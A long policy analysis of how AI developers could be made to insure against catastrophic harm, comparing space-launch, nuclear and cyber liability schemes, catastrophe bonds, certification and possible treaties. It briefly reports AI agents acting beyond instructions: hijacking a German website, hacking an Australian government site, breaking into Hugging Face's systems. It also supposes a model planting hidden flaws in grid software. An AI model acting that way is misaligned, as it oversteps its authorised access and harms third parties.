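Stetler's precedents include crop, flood, medical malpractice, terrorism and nuclear insurance. Reactor operators contribute to the nuclear pool only after an accident too large for ordinary insurance, whereas Stetler's industry pool would cover smaller, more frequent losses. The scheme therefore seems to leave taxpayers with more of the cost of a catastrophe than Price-Anderson does. Stetler argues that federal support keeps private insurers in the market and that conditions for joining the scheme give developers a reason to adopt safer practices.

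Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, builds on private insurance and gives the state a smaller role. The government would set the minimum cover for each developer and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would judge which models were safe to protect their own money, so the government wouldn't have to. Developers would get no liability cap or immunity in return for buying cover.

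Weil proposes annual policies that cover a developer's whole business, like ordinary commercial liability policies. Insurers would reassess the risk if the developer started a new frontier training run or released a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Routine updates would not need a new policy.

Compulsory insurance depends on liability, however. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, criticise the working group for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies pay for the harm they cause. An insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If victims can't prove that a developer was at fault, or that its model caused the harm, the insurer loses nothing and has little reason to make the developer more careful.

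Weil also concedes that private insurers can't cover the worst cases. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI-enabled disaster could cost as much. An insurer would go bankrupt long before paying for such a disaster, so its premiums wouldn't reflect the full risk. Weil would therefore require insurers to publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false assessments, keep some direct public oversight, and have other developers or the government share the cost.

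After a near miss, courts could also award punitive damages large enough to reflect the catastrophe that almost happened. Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented and perhaps unconstitutional, and that juries would have to guess at the probabilities. Developers might then spend money on better lawyers instead of safety.

### Who could pay above the insurance?

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes that frontier developers be jointly liable for catastrophic damage above what the responsible firm can pay. Each developer would then have a financial reason to watch its rivals. The idea resembles the nuclear industry's second layer, which is worth about $15 billion, but far fewer firms would share the cost. Five AI developers would have to contribute $3 billion each to match it.

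Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, suggest that investors could carry some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a special company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them interest every year. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the damage.

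Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand four to six times that amount in addition, because nobody knows the true risk. The developer would so pay 10% to 14% of the bond's value each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million in bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. The interest would depend on an index of each developer's safety practices, so safer companies would pay less.

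The contract has to define the disaster that triggers payment, and each way of doing so has a drawback. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of resources, would be quick but might release money for an incident that did little harm. If payment depended on total AI losses across the industry, nobody would have to work out which company was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents.

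Trout and colleagues doubt that bonds can do much. Investors must put up the full amount in advance, which makes the cover expensive, and bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in cyber insurance. Investors also know much less about the risk than developers do, so someone would still have to inspect the developers and set standards. Reti and Weil agree about the inspections but see them as an advantage, since developers would have to publish more about their safety to sell the bonds. They add that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed.

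Trout and colleagues would combine most of these sources of money. Ordinary insurers would pay first, then a mutual owned by the developers, possibly with help from bonds, and finally the government. They think the government should require premiums, security measures or transparency in return for its promise to pay. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of AI models that no private evaluator could run. The group includes insurers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all of its members endorse every claim.

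| Proposal | Losses covered | Who pays first | Who pays above that | What the state gets for its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's two 2024 papers | Catastrophic events and near misses | Insurer, then developer up to a cap | Government | A fee for each training run |
| Stetler | Harm from frontier models | Insurer | Industry pool for recurring losses, government for extreme ones | Conditions for joining |
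| Weil | Whatever the developer legally owes | Insurer, up to the required minimum | Developer, then possibly its rivals or the government | Nothing specified |
| Reti and Weil | Disasters defined in the bond | Investors, up to the money raised | Developer | No state promise |
| Trout and colleagues | Catastrophic AI losses | Insurers | Developers' mutual and bonds, then government | Premiums, security or transparency rules |

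CSIS also recommends a federal layer above private and industry money, but wants Congress to prepare it in stages while a national database collects evidence on AI incidents. Congress would have to define in advance which AI failures would qualify, how large the losses had to be and which official would certify them.

CSIS cites cyber insurance as a warning. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers argued over whether a policy's exclusion for acts of war applied to a $1.4 billion loss, and they didn't settle until January 2024. Launch accidents rarely raise this kind of question, because a rocket crash is easy to see.

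CSIS argues that if private insurance develops well, the federal layer would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But a guarantee can be a subsidy even if it never pays out, as the French space guarantee was.

### Can insurers price the risk?

AI losses so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada owed over a chatbot's mistake, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An insurer can't calculate a sensible average from figures like these, and past data go out of date as models improve.

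Weil replies that insurers don't need to know the exact probability of a disaster, only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and that they can charge more where evidence is limited. Weil's examples are early cyber policies, the first nuclear insurance, and satellite launches, which insurers covered before there was any record of satellite losses. The satellite example seems to be the only use the main proposals make of the space industry, and it concerns insurance rather than space law.

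The launch market supports Weil only in part. Insurers did price third-party cover, but there has been no large claim, so nobody knows whether the price was right. Insurers may also be willing to cover AI developers without charging careless ones more than careful ones. Weil thinks they would charge them differently, because insurers would charge extra for models that were hard to evaluate and developers would open up to testing to pay less.

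Insurers can also simulate a disaster. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes an exercise in which they estimate what they and the government would each have to pay after an attack on a cloud network. This helps them estimate the size of the loss, but not its probability.

### Would insurance make developers safer?

A company with insurance has less to lose from an accident, so its insurer has to push it towards safety strongly enough to offset this. The record of cyber insurance isn't encouraging. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, two critics of regulation through insurance, found that cyber insurers competed on price, asked few questions about security and often reimbursed ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. According to a post by the Institute for Law & AI, they expect much the same of AI insurance.

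*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain why insurers succeed at regulating some industries and fail at others. Insurance can improve safety only if something was already making companies too careless. Trout finds this is less of a problem when accidents hurt a company's own customers, because customers can leave, but the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack may never have used the product. Trout adds that developers are racing for market share, that safety research also helps their rivals, and that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident.

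Whether insurers correct these problems depends on the market. If many insurers compete, strict ones lose business to lenient ones, as happened in cyber insurance. Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and leads to a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual. A company couldn't meet the requirement with a captive insurer that covered no other company. In the first 2024 paper, Trout responds to the worry about a monopoly by suggesting that the government could regulate premiums or developers could own the insurer.

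Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The largest technology companies could pay that themselves, so they would gain little from insurance except the insurer's scrutiny. Smaller developers probably couldn't pay that much. In 2025, Trout was unsure whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, since both depended on investors to cover their losses.

Insurers may not know enough about AI to provide useful scrutiny. Weil replies that they can hire the same experts as anyone else, and would have more reason to listen to them because their own money would be at stake. But those experts would need access to the models, and CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers can't properly judge frontier models when developers restrict who may use them. Compulsory insurance would probably help, since a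 developer that refused to let an insurer examine its models might be unable to operate.

Trout now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, and so has an interest in the answer. The 2025 paper says AIUC didn't fund it.

### Certification instead of insurance

The main rival idea is to protect developers from lawsuits if a private body certifies their safety practices. Dean Ball, a policy writer, set it out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license the private bodies, and developers would choose among them. Ball argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good detailed rules, while private experts can keep their standards up to date.

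Fathom, a non-profit, turned the idea into model legislation, and several states have taken it up:

- California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a shield against liability, but it failed in the 2026 session.
- Connecticut passed a law in 2026 for a voluntary pilot, starting in July 2027, with up to five certifying bodies. A certificate will count as evidence in a developer's favour in court, but it won't block a lawsuit.
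- Ohio's HB 628, still in committee in August, would presume that a certified developer wasn't liable for the kinds of harm that the certificate covered. A victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or of lying to the certifier or hiding serious risks.

In July, members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed certifiers and have them report to federal officials.

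Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling risky investments could shop around among credit-rating agencies for a favourable rating. Supporters of certification answer that the government could withdraw a lenient certifier's licence. Weil responds that a government with enough expertise to catch lenient certifiers wouldn't need to rely on certifiers.

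A CSIS study, which Fathom funded, defends certification. It points out that the Connecticut and Ohio bills bar a certifier's staff from owning shares in or working for the companies they examine, and that an insurer could use a certificate while still risking its own money. The bills' rules remove some conflicts of interest, but a certifier would still depend on developers for its income. Requiring both a certificate and insurance would address more of Weil's concern, and Weil wants to amend the FRONTIER Act to add the insurance.

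Certification also provides no money for victims. If a certified developer's model caused $1 billion of damage through ordinary carelessness, victims under Ohio's bill would probably get nothing from the developer. Under Weil's proposal, they could sue and collect from the insurer, up to the policy limit.

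## Would the space model work for a state answerable for AI developers on its territory?

The space model would work only if states first agreed to pay for AI harm abroad, and none has. When a state owes compensation under a space treaty, its national space law determines how much it can recover from the company. No treaty makes a state strictly liable for harm that an AI developer on its territory causes in another country, so states currently have no such liability to pass on to developers.

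### What a state owes today

State liability of this kind is an exception in international law. According to the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) by the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts rules of international law, states have accepted it "essentially in the case of outer space activities". Under the Commission's principles for other hazardous activities, the operator is the main party that pays.

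A state may still be responsible for AI harm if the harmful conduct counts as its own. That is easy to establish when a government agency runs the system, but hard when a company does. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) explains that the state must then have had "effective control", a test from a 1986 International Court of Justice judgment. In that case, financing and equipping an armed group and selecting its targets were not enough. A government that only funds a developer or buys its models would therefore not normally be responsible for what the models do.

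A state may also be responsible if it fails to take care to prevent its territory from being used to harm other states, a duty known as "due diligence". Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that this duty "arguably" covers AI agents (systems that act without constant human supervision) developed or deployed on a state's territory, whether the harm comes from a malfunction or from misuse. It adds that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and an agent's actions may not be foreseeable.

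A government that properly examines an AI model owes nothing if the model still shuts down a foreign hospital network, whereas under space law it must pay for all the damage if a rocket it properly examined falls on the hospital.

The law on due diligence is also unsettled. The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings to lead the work, according to its online guide, *Due diligence in international law*. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, told fellow members in July that they still needed to distinguish between the duty not to allow harm, the duty to prevent it, and due diligence as the standard for judging prevention. He also thought better technology raises the standard for what a state ought to know. If so, a government that builds an expert AI testing institute might take on a heavier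 duty than one that stays ignorant.

The Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) are more specific. They require a state to authorise a hazardous activity in advance, assess the risk, notify the states likely to suffer harm and wait up to six months for their reply. A state that applied this to a model released worldwide would have to notify nearly every government. But the articles never became a treaty, and they cover only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". They might cover an AI system that opened a dam, but probably not one that erased a foreign bank's records, even if the second did more damage.

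Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life already obliges states to regulate AI that might threaten human existence. Even if a court agreed, the duty would only be to regulate, so a state that had regulated reasonably would still owe victims nothing.

Cross-border incidents have already happened. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a noticeboard for other agents. It also describes an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian government website without instructions. So far these have been matters between companies, or between companies and governments, rather than between states.

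### What recent proposals would change

Most writing on the subject from 2026 would make the company pay, not its government. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) calls for three legal changes to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about new rules to replace the withdrawn AI Liability Directive.

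The most detailed proposal is a model law, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable if their models killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or caused $1 billion of property damage. Developers couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own. Tech Policy Press's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* argues similarly from the American law on ultrahazardous activities, which courts have applied to blasting. Federal law doesn't settle whether rocket launches count as ultrahazardous, so the United States could owe a foreign state compensation for an accident while the launch company owed nothing. A strict liability law for AI would avoid that uncertainty.

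Others want an international agreement. Koh and Walton's *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (2026) calls for urgent legal efforts between states. ICT4Peace (2026) proposes a treaty limited to the most extreme risks, such as loss of control over frontier systems. The proposal's precedent is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

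The fullest treatment of compensation is by Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, who sorts risks by how complex they are and how quickly someone has to respond. Private insurers cope well with simple, quick harms. They cope badly with complex, slow ones such as environmental decline, and AI can cause harm of every type. Tran compares several existing schemes:

- The no-fault funds for COVID-19 vaccine injuries paid people in countries with weak courts without making them prove anyone was careless. Tran thinks this would be harder to justify for AI, because vaccination is a public good and AI development is mostly commercial.
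- International lending through the International Monetary Fund shows that rival governments can act together when a crisis moves quickly.
- The nuclear conventions direct all claims to the plant's operator and stack private, national and international money.

Tran expects a workable system for AI to combine strict liability, pooled funds, channelling of liability and international risk-sharing, but doesn't propose a particular design. Tran leaves space law out of the comparison, although it is the main field in which states have agreed to pay for damage regardless of fault.

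The closest thing to a general version of the space model is Principle 4 in the Centre for International Law's *Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), which reproduces the Commission's text. It recommends that states make operators liable without fault and require them to hold insurance or other security. Where appropriate, states should also require an industry fund, and they should find more money if these measures fall short. The principles aren't binding and, like the articles on prevention, cover only physical harm.

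### Is there a licence to attach conditions to?

Space laws put the insurance requirement, the waivers and the cap into a licence that every operator needs anyway. The main AI countries don't seem to have an equivalent for training or releasing a frontier model. According to CFR's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global*, the US national framework relies on future federal legislation and existing regulators. India's 2025 guidelines are non-binding, and a Brazilian bill is waiting for a vote in the lower house.

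Deciding who would need a licence is the easier part. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* suggests covering systems trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ computing operations that are also far more capable than earlier ones. A bipartisan US congressional discussion draft published in June would use a similar threshold, and the Future of Life Institute's model law also starts at 10²⁶.

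Deciding what the licence should cover is harder. A launch licence covers a flight, but a developer trains a model, tests it, uses it internally, releases it and then keeps changing it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, so a licence that applied only from release would not have covered the incident. The 2001 articles call for new authorisation of any "major change", and a regulator would have to decide which of a developer's frequent updates qualified.

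A state without a licensing system could instead regulate AI developers through their supply of computing power. Luo (2026) recommends this as a way for states to meet their due diligence duties over hostile AI operations that fall short of armed force. It might also work for insurance if data centres refused to host very large training runs unless the customer proved it was insured, but this would fail if the developer owned the data centre and nobody inspected it.

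### Is there a single event to insure?

A launch has a clear end, and an American launch operator's compulsory insurance can stop 30 days after a satellite separates from its rocket. Millions of people may use an AI model for years, so the nearest parallel in space is a satellite in orbit, where the space laws are weakest. The United States has no insurance requirement or guarantee for that phase, and the French guarantee doesn't cover collisions in orbit.

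Who pays could depend on how the law defines an event. Suppose a flaw in one model causes $50 billion of losses through 10,000 separate frauds of $5 million each. If a $60 million cap applies to each fraud, the developer owes the whole $50 billion, because no single fraud reaches the cap. If the law treats the frauds as one event, the developer owes $60 million and the state owes the rest.

The Future of Life Institute would count harm either per event or over any 12 months, and the frauds would meet its threshold for catastrophic harm either way. An annual total would suit a cap too, since nobody would have to argue about where one event ended and another began. But a developer that reached its annual cap in March would have no further financial reason to take care until the following year.

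Some harm might also take years to appear. Tran notes that the Paris Convention on nuclear accidents generally gives victims ten years to claim for property damage and, in many member countries, 30 years for injuries. An AI model could write a hidden weakness into a power grid's software that caused damage long after the developer had replaced the model, so an AI scheme would need a similar claim period and insurance that lasted as long.

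### Can a regulator estimate a maximum probable loss?

The FAA can estimate the maximum probable loss (MPL) of a launch because debris follows physical laws and the agency knows roughly who lives under the flight path. Reddy, in a blog post comparing AI with nuclear power, argues that nuclear insurers could similarly rely on stable reactor designs, physical limits on how reactors can fail and earlier incidents. AI models change quickly, their failures are poorly understood, and there is no base rate for AI catastrophes. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI calls estimating a system's unrealised catastrophic risk a "formidable epistemic challenge".

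The FAA's threshold of 1 in 10 million makes this worse. Suppose a new AI model could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and the next largest plausible loss is $2 billion. If the regulator puts the chance of the disaster at 1 in 1 million, the MPL is $1 trillion. If it puts the chance at 1 in 100 million, the disaster falls below the threshold and the MPL is $2 billion. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for an AI model, yet the required insurance would differ by a factor of 500.

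In practice a legal ceiling, like the $500 million one for American launches, would probably determine how much insurance a developer needed, so the regulator might as well choose an amount directly, as France did. It could also pick a few plausible disasters, such as a week-long power cut or an attack on hospital records, estimate the cost of each and require cover for the most expensive one that insurers would accept. The regulator would then need to estimate how bad a disaster could be, but not how likely it was. This method wouldn't give careful developers a lower requirement, so the regulator would have to reward them through a fee or the licence conditions.

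### Can victims trace the harm to one developer?

Debris that falls from the sky could usually have come from only one company's rocket, but an AI model may pass through several companies. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on a model an American company has released openly. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, victims can easily find the local company, but it is legally unsettled whether the American company owes them anything.

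Even under strict liability, victims still have to prove what caused their loss. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, several people and many steps may lie between its answers and the outbreak. Reddy suggests requiring developers to be more open about their systems, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened, and presuming causation in some cases.

If liability were channelled to one party, victims would at least know whom to sue. French launch law and the nuclear conventions both do this, but a nuclear operator is rich and controls the plant. Tran points out that in AI, directing claims to the businesses that deploy a model could ruin start-ups in poorer countries, while directing them to developers might unfairly charge them for harm they couldn't have prevented. Tran considers it nearly infeasible to choose the right party.

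For catastrophic harm, the choice seems easier than Tran suggests, because hardly any deployers could pay for it. The Future of Life Institute would exempt deployers, users and data-centre companies from its strict liability rule and hold every frontier developer in the chain liable for the full amount. The developers would divide the cost according to how much each contributed, and contracts that shifted it back to customers would be void. Germany and Austria objected to channelling liability when states drafted the Paris Convention, partly because it can free a negligent supplier from liability. The model law partly answers this objection by leaving ordinary negligence claims in place, so a hospital that switched off a model's safeguards could still be sued.

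Openly released models are the hardest case, because the developer can't recall the copies or control what people do with them. The model law keeps the developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after release, but a launching state's liability for a satellite has no end date. If states accepted the same permanent liability for AI, the developer's home state alone would have to pay for harm from these models from the sixth year. The risk could also last longer than it does for a dead satellite in low orbit, which eventually falls and burns up, because people can keep copying a model indefinitely.

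It is also unclear which state should pay. Applied to AI, the definition of a launching state could cover the developer's home country, a country that commissioned the model and any country whose data centres trained it, with each liable for the full amount. They would also be liable for deliberate misuse by foreigners. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an operation in which state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model, according to Tech Policy Press. If such hackers used an American model to attack a German utility, strict liability would make the United States pay Germany for another government's attack. The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception, which could cover many of the worst cases.

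### Are there enough insurers?

AI developers can get enough insurance for a small first layer of cover, but not for a catastrophe. OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks would pay 0.6% of a $50 billion claim. Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide $20 billion for one company, but even that would pay only 40%.

American and French space law let a company show that it has enough money or other security instead of buying insurance, an option that may suit AI better. *AI Deals Call For Tailored Approach To Address Hidden Risks* (Williams and Edward Tran, 2026) reports that OpenAI secured $122 billion in committed capital in March 2026. But committed capital isn't set aside for victims. By the time of an accident, the company may have spent what it has received, and investors may then withhold the rest. A regulator that accepted assets instead of insurance would need the developer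 to keep some of them in a separate account.

### A $50 billion accident under three designs

Suppose states sign a treaty that makes them strictly liable for AI harm abroad, and a model then causes $50 billion of damage in other countries in a single event. The developer's government pays the foreign governments and tries to recover the money from the developer. The table shows who bears the cost under each type of space law the government could have copied, for a developer that can pay up to $100 billion and for one that can pay up to $5 billion. In both cases, the developer is legally liable for the damage and one dollar equals one euro. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

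| Design | Developer's assets | Insurer | Developer | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French or British cap of 60 million | 100 or 5 | 0.06 | nothing | 49.94 |
| American tiers | 100 | 0.5 | 45.5 | 4 |
| American tiers | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 44.5 |
| Operator's indemnity without a cap | 100 | 0.5 | 49.5 | nothing |
| Operator's indemnity without a cap | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 44.5 |

Under a French- or British-style cap, the state bears 99.88% of the loss. The richer developer pays nothing from its own funds, although it could have covered the whole loss twice.

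The American design combines $500 million of insurance, the most the FAA can require, with a government guarantee of roughly $4 billion above it. The developer owes everything beyond that, or 91% of the $50 billion total. If Congress refused to fund the guarantee, the developer could owe 99%. But the FAA's indemnity clause excuses an operator from repaying losses above the guarantee if the operator isn't liable. If the developer had taken reasonable care and the law required proof of negligence, the government would bear $49.5 billion. That outcome is more likely for AI than for rockets, since the harm may be one no reasonable developer would have expected.

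With an uncapped indemnity, like the one in British law before 2015, the state recovers the full amount from the richer developer. It recovers no more from the poorer one than it would under the American tiers, because both designs take all that developer has.

Without a treaty, victims would bear much of the amount in the last column. Foreign victims who sued and won under a French type of law would still collect $49.94 billion from the state guarantee. Under a British type they would have no guarantee, because section 34 of the Space Industry Act covers only damage in the United Kingdom. Under an American type they could collect up to $4 billion if Congress agreed. The operator's indemnity alone would give them nothing.

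### A higher cap, a fee or a pool

Raising the cap has the largest effect on rich developers. With a cap of $5 billion, the state's share of the $50 billion falls to 90%. With a cap of $20 billion it falls to 60%, provided the developer can pay. A cap could also rise with the company's value. If it were a quarter of that value on the day the company received its licence, it would be $200 billion for a developer worth $800 billion and $500 million for a start-up worth $2 billion. These figures are illustrative. France's fixed amounts don't vary with a company's value.

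With a fee, the state still pays for damage above the cap on a developer's liability, but it charges developers each year for taking on that risk. If each developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $50 billion accident, a state that caps liability at $60 million should charge each one about $50 million a year. With a $20 billion cap, the fair fee is $30 million. Five developers paying $50 million each would need 200 years to cover one accident, so the state would have to borrow, which most rich states could do. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the fee is ten times too low, and nobody would know until it was too late to collect the difference.

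A pool would share the loss among developers, as the American nuclear scheme does. Five developers would each have to contribute $9.9 billion to cover the $49.5 billion above $500 million of insurance. A pool of $15 billion, similar in size to the nuclear one, would leave the state with $34.5 billion, or 69% of the total loss. The Paris and Brussels nuclear conventions provide much less. Tran gives their layers as at least €700 million of private cover, €500 million of national money and €300 million from the member states together. That €1.5 billion would cover 3% of the loss from this accident.

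Pools are also less reliable for AI companies than for reactor operators. A disaster caused by one company's model might make investors doubt all AI companies, so each would have to find billions of dollars just as its funding dried up. Collecting part of the money in advance would reduce this risk.

The measures work better together. With a $20 billion cap and a $15 billion pool funded by its rivals, the richer developer and its insurer would pay $20 billion, the pool $15 billion and the state $15 billion, or 30%. With the poorer developer, the state would pay $29.5 billion, or 59%, still far below 99.88%.

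### The case for adopting the model

The best argument for the model is that foreign victims would have someone to collect from. Suppose the $50 billion falls on 3 million small businesses in 30 countries, about $17,000 each. Few of them could afford to sue in California. Even for a single victim, it is often unclear which court has jurisdiction and which country's law applies. Tran gives the example of an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked the mayor to a bribery scandal, but never did. Under a treaty, the victims' governments could claim on behalf of everyone at once.

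That benefit depends on the treaty's wording. On Perry's reading, the Liability Convention doesn't cover purely economic loss, so an AI treaty that copied it would exclude businesses that lost orders but suffered no property damage. A government that can pay could also refuse to, because the Convention's Claims Commission can bind it only with its consent.

The other main argument is that a state facing a $50 billion bill would supervise its developers more closely. This seems plausible, but the effect is easy to overstate. Governments already have reasons to supervise AI companies, since an accident would probably harm their own citizens too. The officials who decide how many inspectors to hire also don't pay the compensation themselves, and it may fall due under a later government.

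Liability could also make a government less open. After an accident, the state facing the claim would also have the best access to the developer's records, and the 2001 articles allow a state to withhold information to protect national security or industrial secrets. A treaty could partly fix this by requiring a state that withheld the records to prove that its developer's model did not cause the accident.

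### The case against

A state guarantee is a subsidy. Tran warns that public compensation schemes could make taxpayers bear the losses while companies keep the profits, weaken companies' incentive to take care, and encourage countries to compete through lax regulation. According to Tran, few scholars want the state to fully underwrite AI harm unless the government takes part in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. The subsidy would also be much larger for AI than for space launches. On the assumptions above, a free guarantee above a $60 million cap is worth about $50 million a year to each developer, whereas the American launch guarantee is worth at most about $400 per launch on the FAA's probabilities.

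Supporters can reply that the state should charge for the guarantee. They can also point out that governments may end up paying for a disaster even without a guarantee, having collected no fee and set no conditions. Reddy adds that without a government backstop, firms would underinvest in preventing accidents that would bankrupt them. But a bankrupt developer loses everything whether or not the state guarantees compensation for victims, so only the conditions attached to the guarantee could make developers more careful.

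The risk of setting the wrong fee is a stronger objection. A fee based on a wrong estimate could make a reckless developer look cheap to insure and give the public false confidence. A flat fee doesn't make developers more careful, and a fee that varies with risk helps only if the regulator can tell safer developers from riskier ones. The usual reply, that any fee is better than none, is therefore right about the state's revenue but not about safety.

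Some harms would exceed any state's means. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* concludes that if an AI system killed one million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance. At the FAA's $3 million per casualty, compensation would be $3 trillion, roughly France's annual GDP. Liability can't do much about accidents of that size, whoever bears it. To protect the public, the FAA refuses to license launches that exceed its risk limits rather than relying on liability. An AI regulator could do the same without a treaty, state guarantee or liability cap.

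Getting states to agree to a treaty may be the largest obstacle. When the Soviet Union and the United States accepted strict liability in 1972, both were launching rockets and both could be hit by the other's debris. Today only a few states have frontier developers, while every state could be a victim, so the host states would be promising far more than they received. Tran also expects the rivalry between the United States and China to make an agreement on liability or insurance difficult. GCSP is more hopeful about the two countries, but it finds that they agree most strongly on testing frontier models before deployment, which commits a government to much less than accepting liability would.

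### A developer that can move

France and the United States both require their own companies to get a licence for launches abroad, so a French or American launch company can't avoid the requirement just by launching from another country. AI developers don't need a launch site, and they could get around a similar rule by setting up a new parent company abroad. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* warns that differences between national rules already let companies work from permissive countries and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries.

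A state with a large market could influence AI developers by controlling access to its customers, an option that space law lacks. A rocket company doesn't need customers in the countries it flies over, but an AI developer usually wants customers abroad. The state could therefore bar cloud companies and other intermediaries from offering models whose developers lack approved insurance, wherever those developers are based. This wouldn't stop people from downloading an open model from abroad.

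A developer's incentive to move depends on the size of the risk. A fee of $50 million a year is about 0.04% of the capital that OpenAI secured in March 2026, and no large developer would relocate to save it. If the regulator put the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100, the fair fee would be $10 billion a year, and a developer might well leave. Under the 2001 articles, states discussing a risky activity must consider whether it could be done elsewhere. For AI, that could harm the public, because moving the developer wouldn't move the risk away from its potential victims.

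A developer could also leave after the damage was already likely. A launching state keeps that status permanently, and if an AI treaty copied this rule, the former host would stay liable for every model trained there, with no company left to pursue. French law requires an operator to get permission before handing over control of a satellite. A host state could similarly refuse to release a departing developer from its licence until the developer had bought insurance for its existing models or left money to cover claims.

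### A small host state

Suppose a country that produces $50 billion a year adopts the French cap to persuade a foreign developer to build a data centre there. If a model trained there caused the $50 billion accident, the country would owe almost a full year's output. If the treaty followed the Liability Convention, victims' governments could demand the full amount from the small country even if the developer's home state was also liable. The two states could agree in advance on how to divide the cost, but the small one would still have to pay first and recover the other's share afterwards.

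Due diligence is more lenient than strict liability for a state with limited capacity. Oyarzábal and several other members of the International Law Commission want a state's capacity to be considered when judging whether it took enough care. Strict liability doesn't take capacity into account, because it depends on the damage rather than the state's conduct.

Tran observes that high compulsory insurance, such as the Paris Convention on nuclear liability requires, can exclude states with little capital or weak insurance markets. The Vienna Convention, another nuclear liability treaty, lets each state set its own minimum, which keeps those states in but leaves victims with less. Tran also recalls that nuclear states argued over whether a country with little or no nuclear industry should help pay for larger and riskier plants elsewhere. Countries without AI developers would likewise ask whether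 they should pay into an international AI fund.

One answer is to base contributions to the fund on how much frontier computing power each state hosts. The small country would then pay in proportion to its data centre, and the fund would protect it from claims it could never pay alone. Until such a fund exists, the country would be safer not giving an open-ended guarantee. Before construction starts, it could require the developer's parent company or home government to promise to cover any claim. If both refused, that could be a sign that they consider the risk too high.
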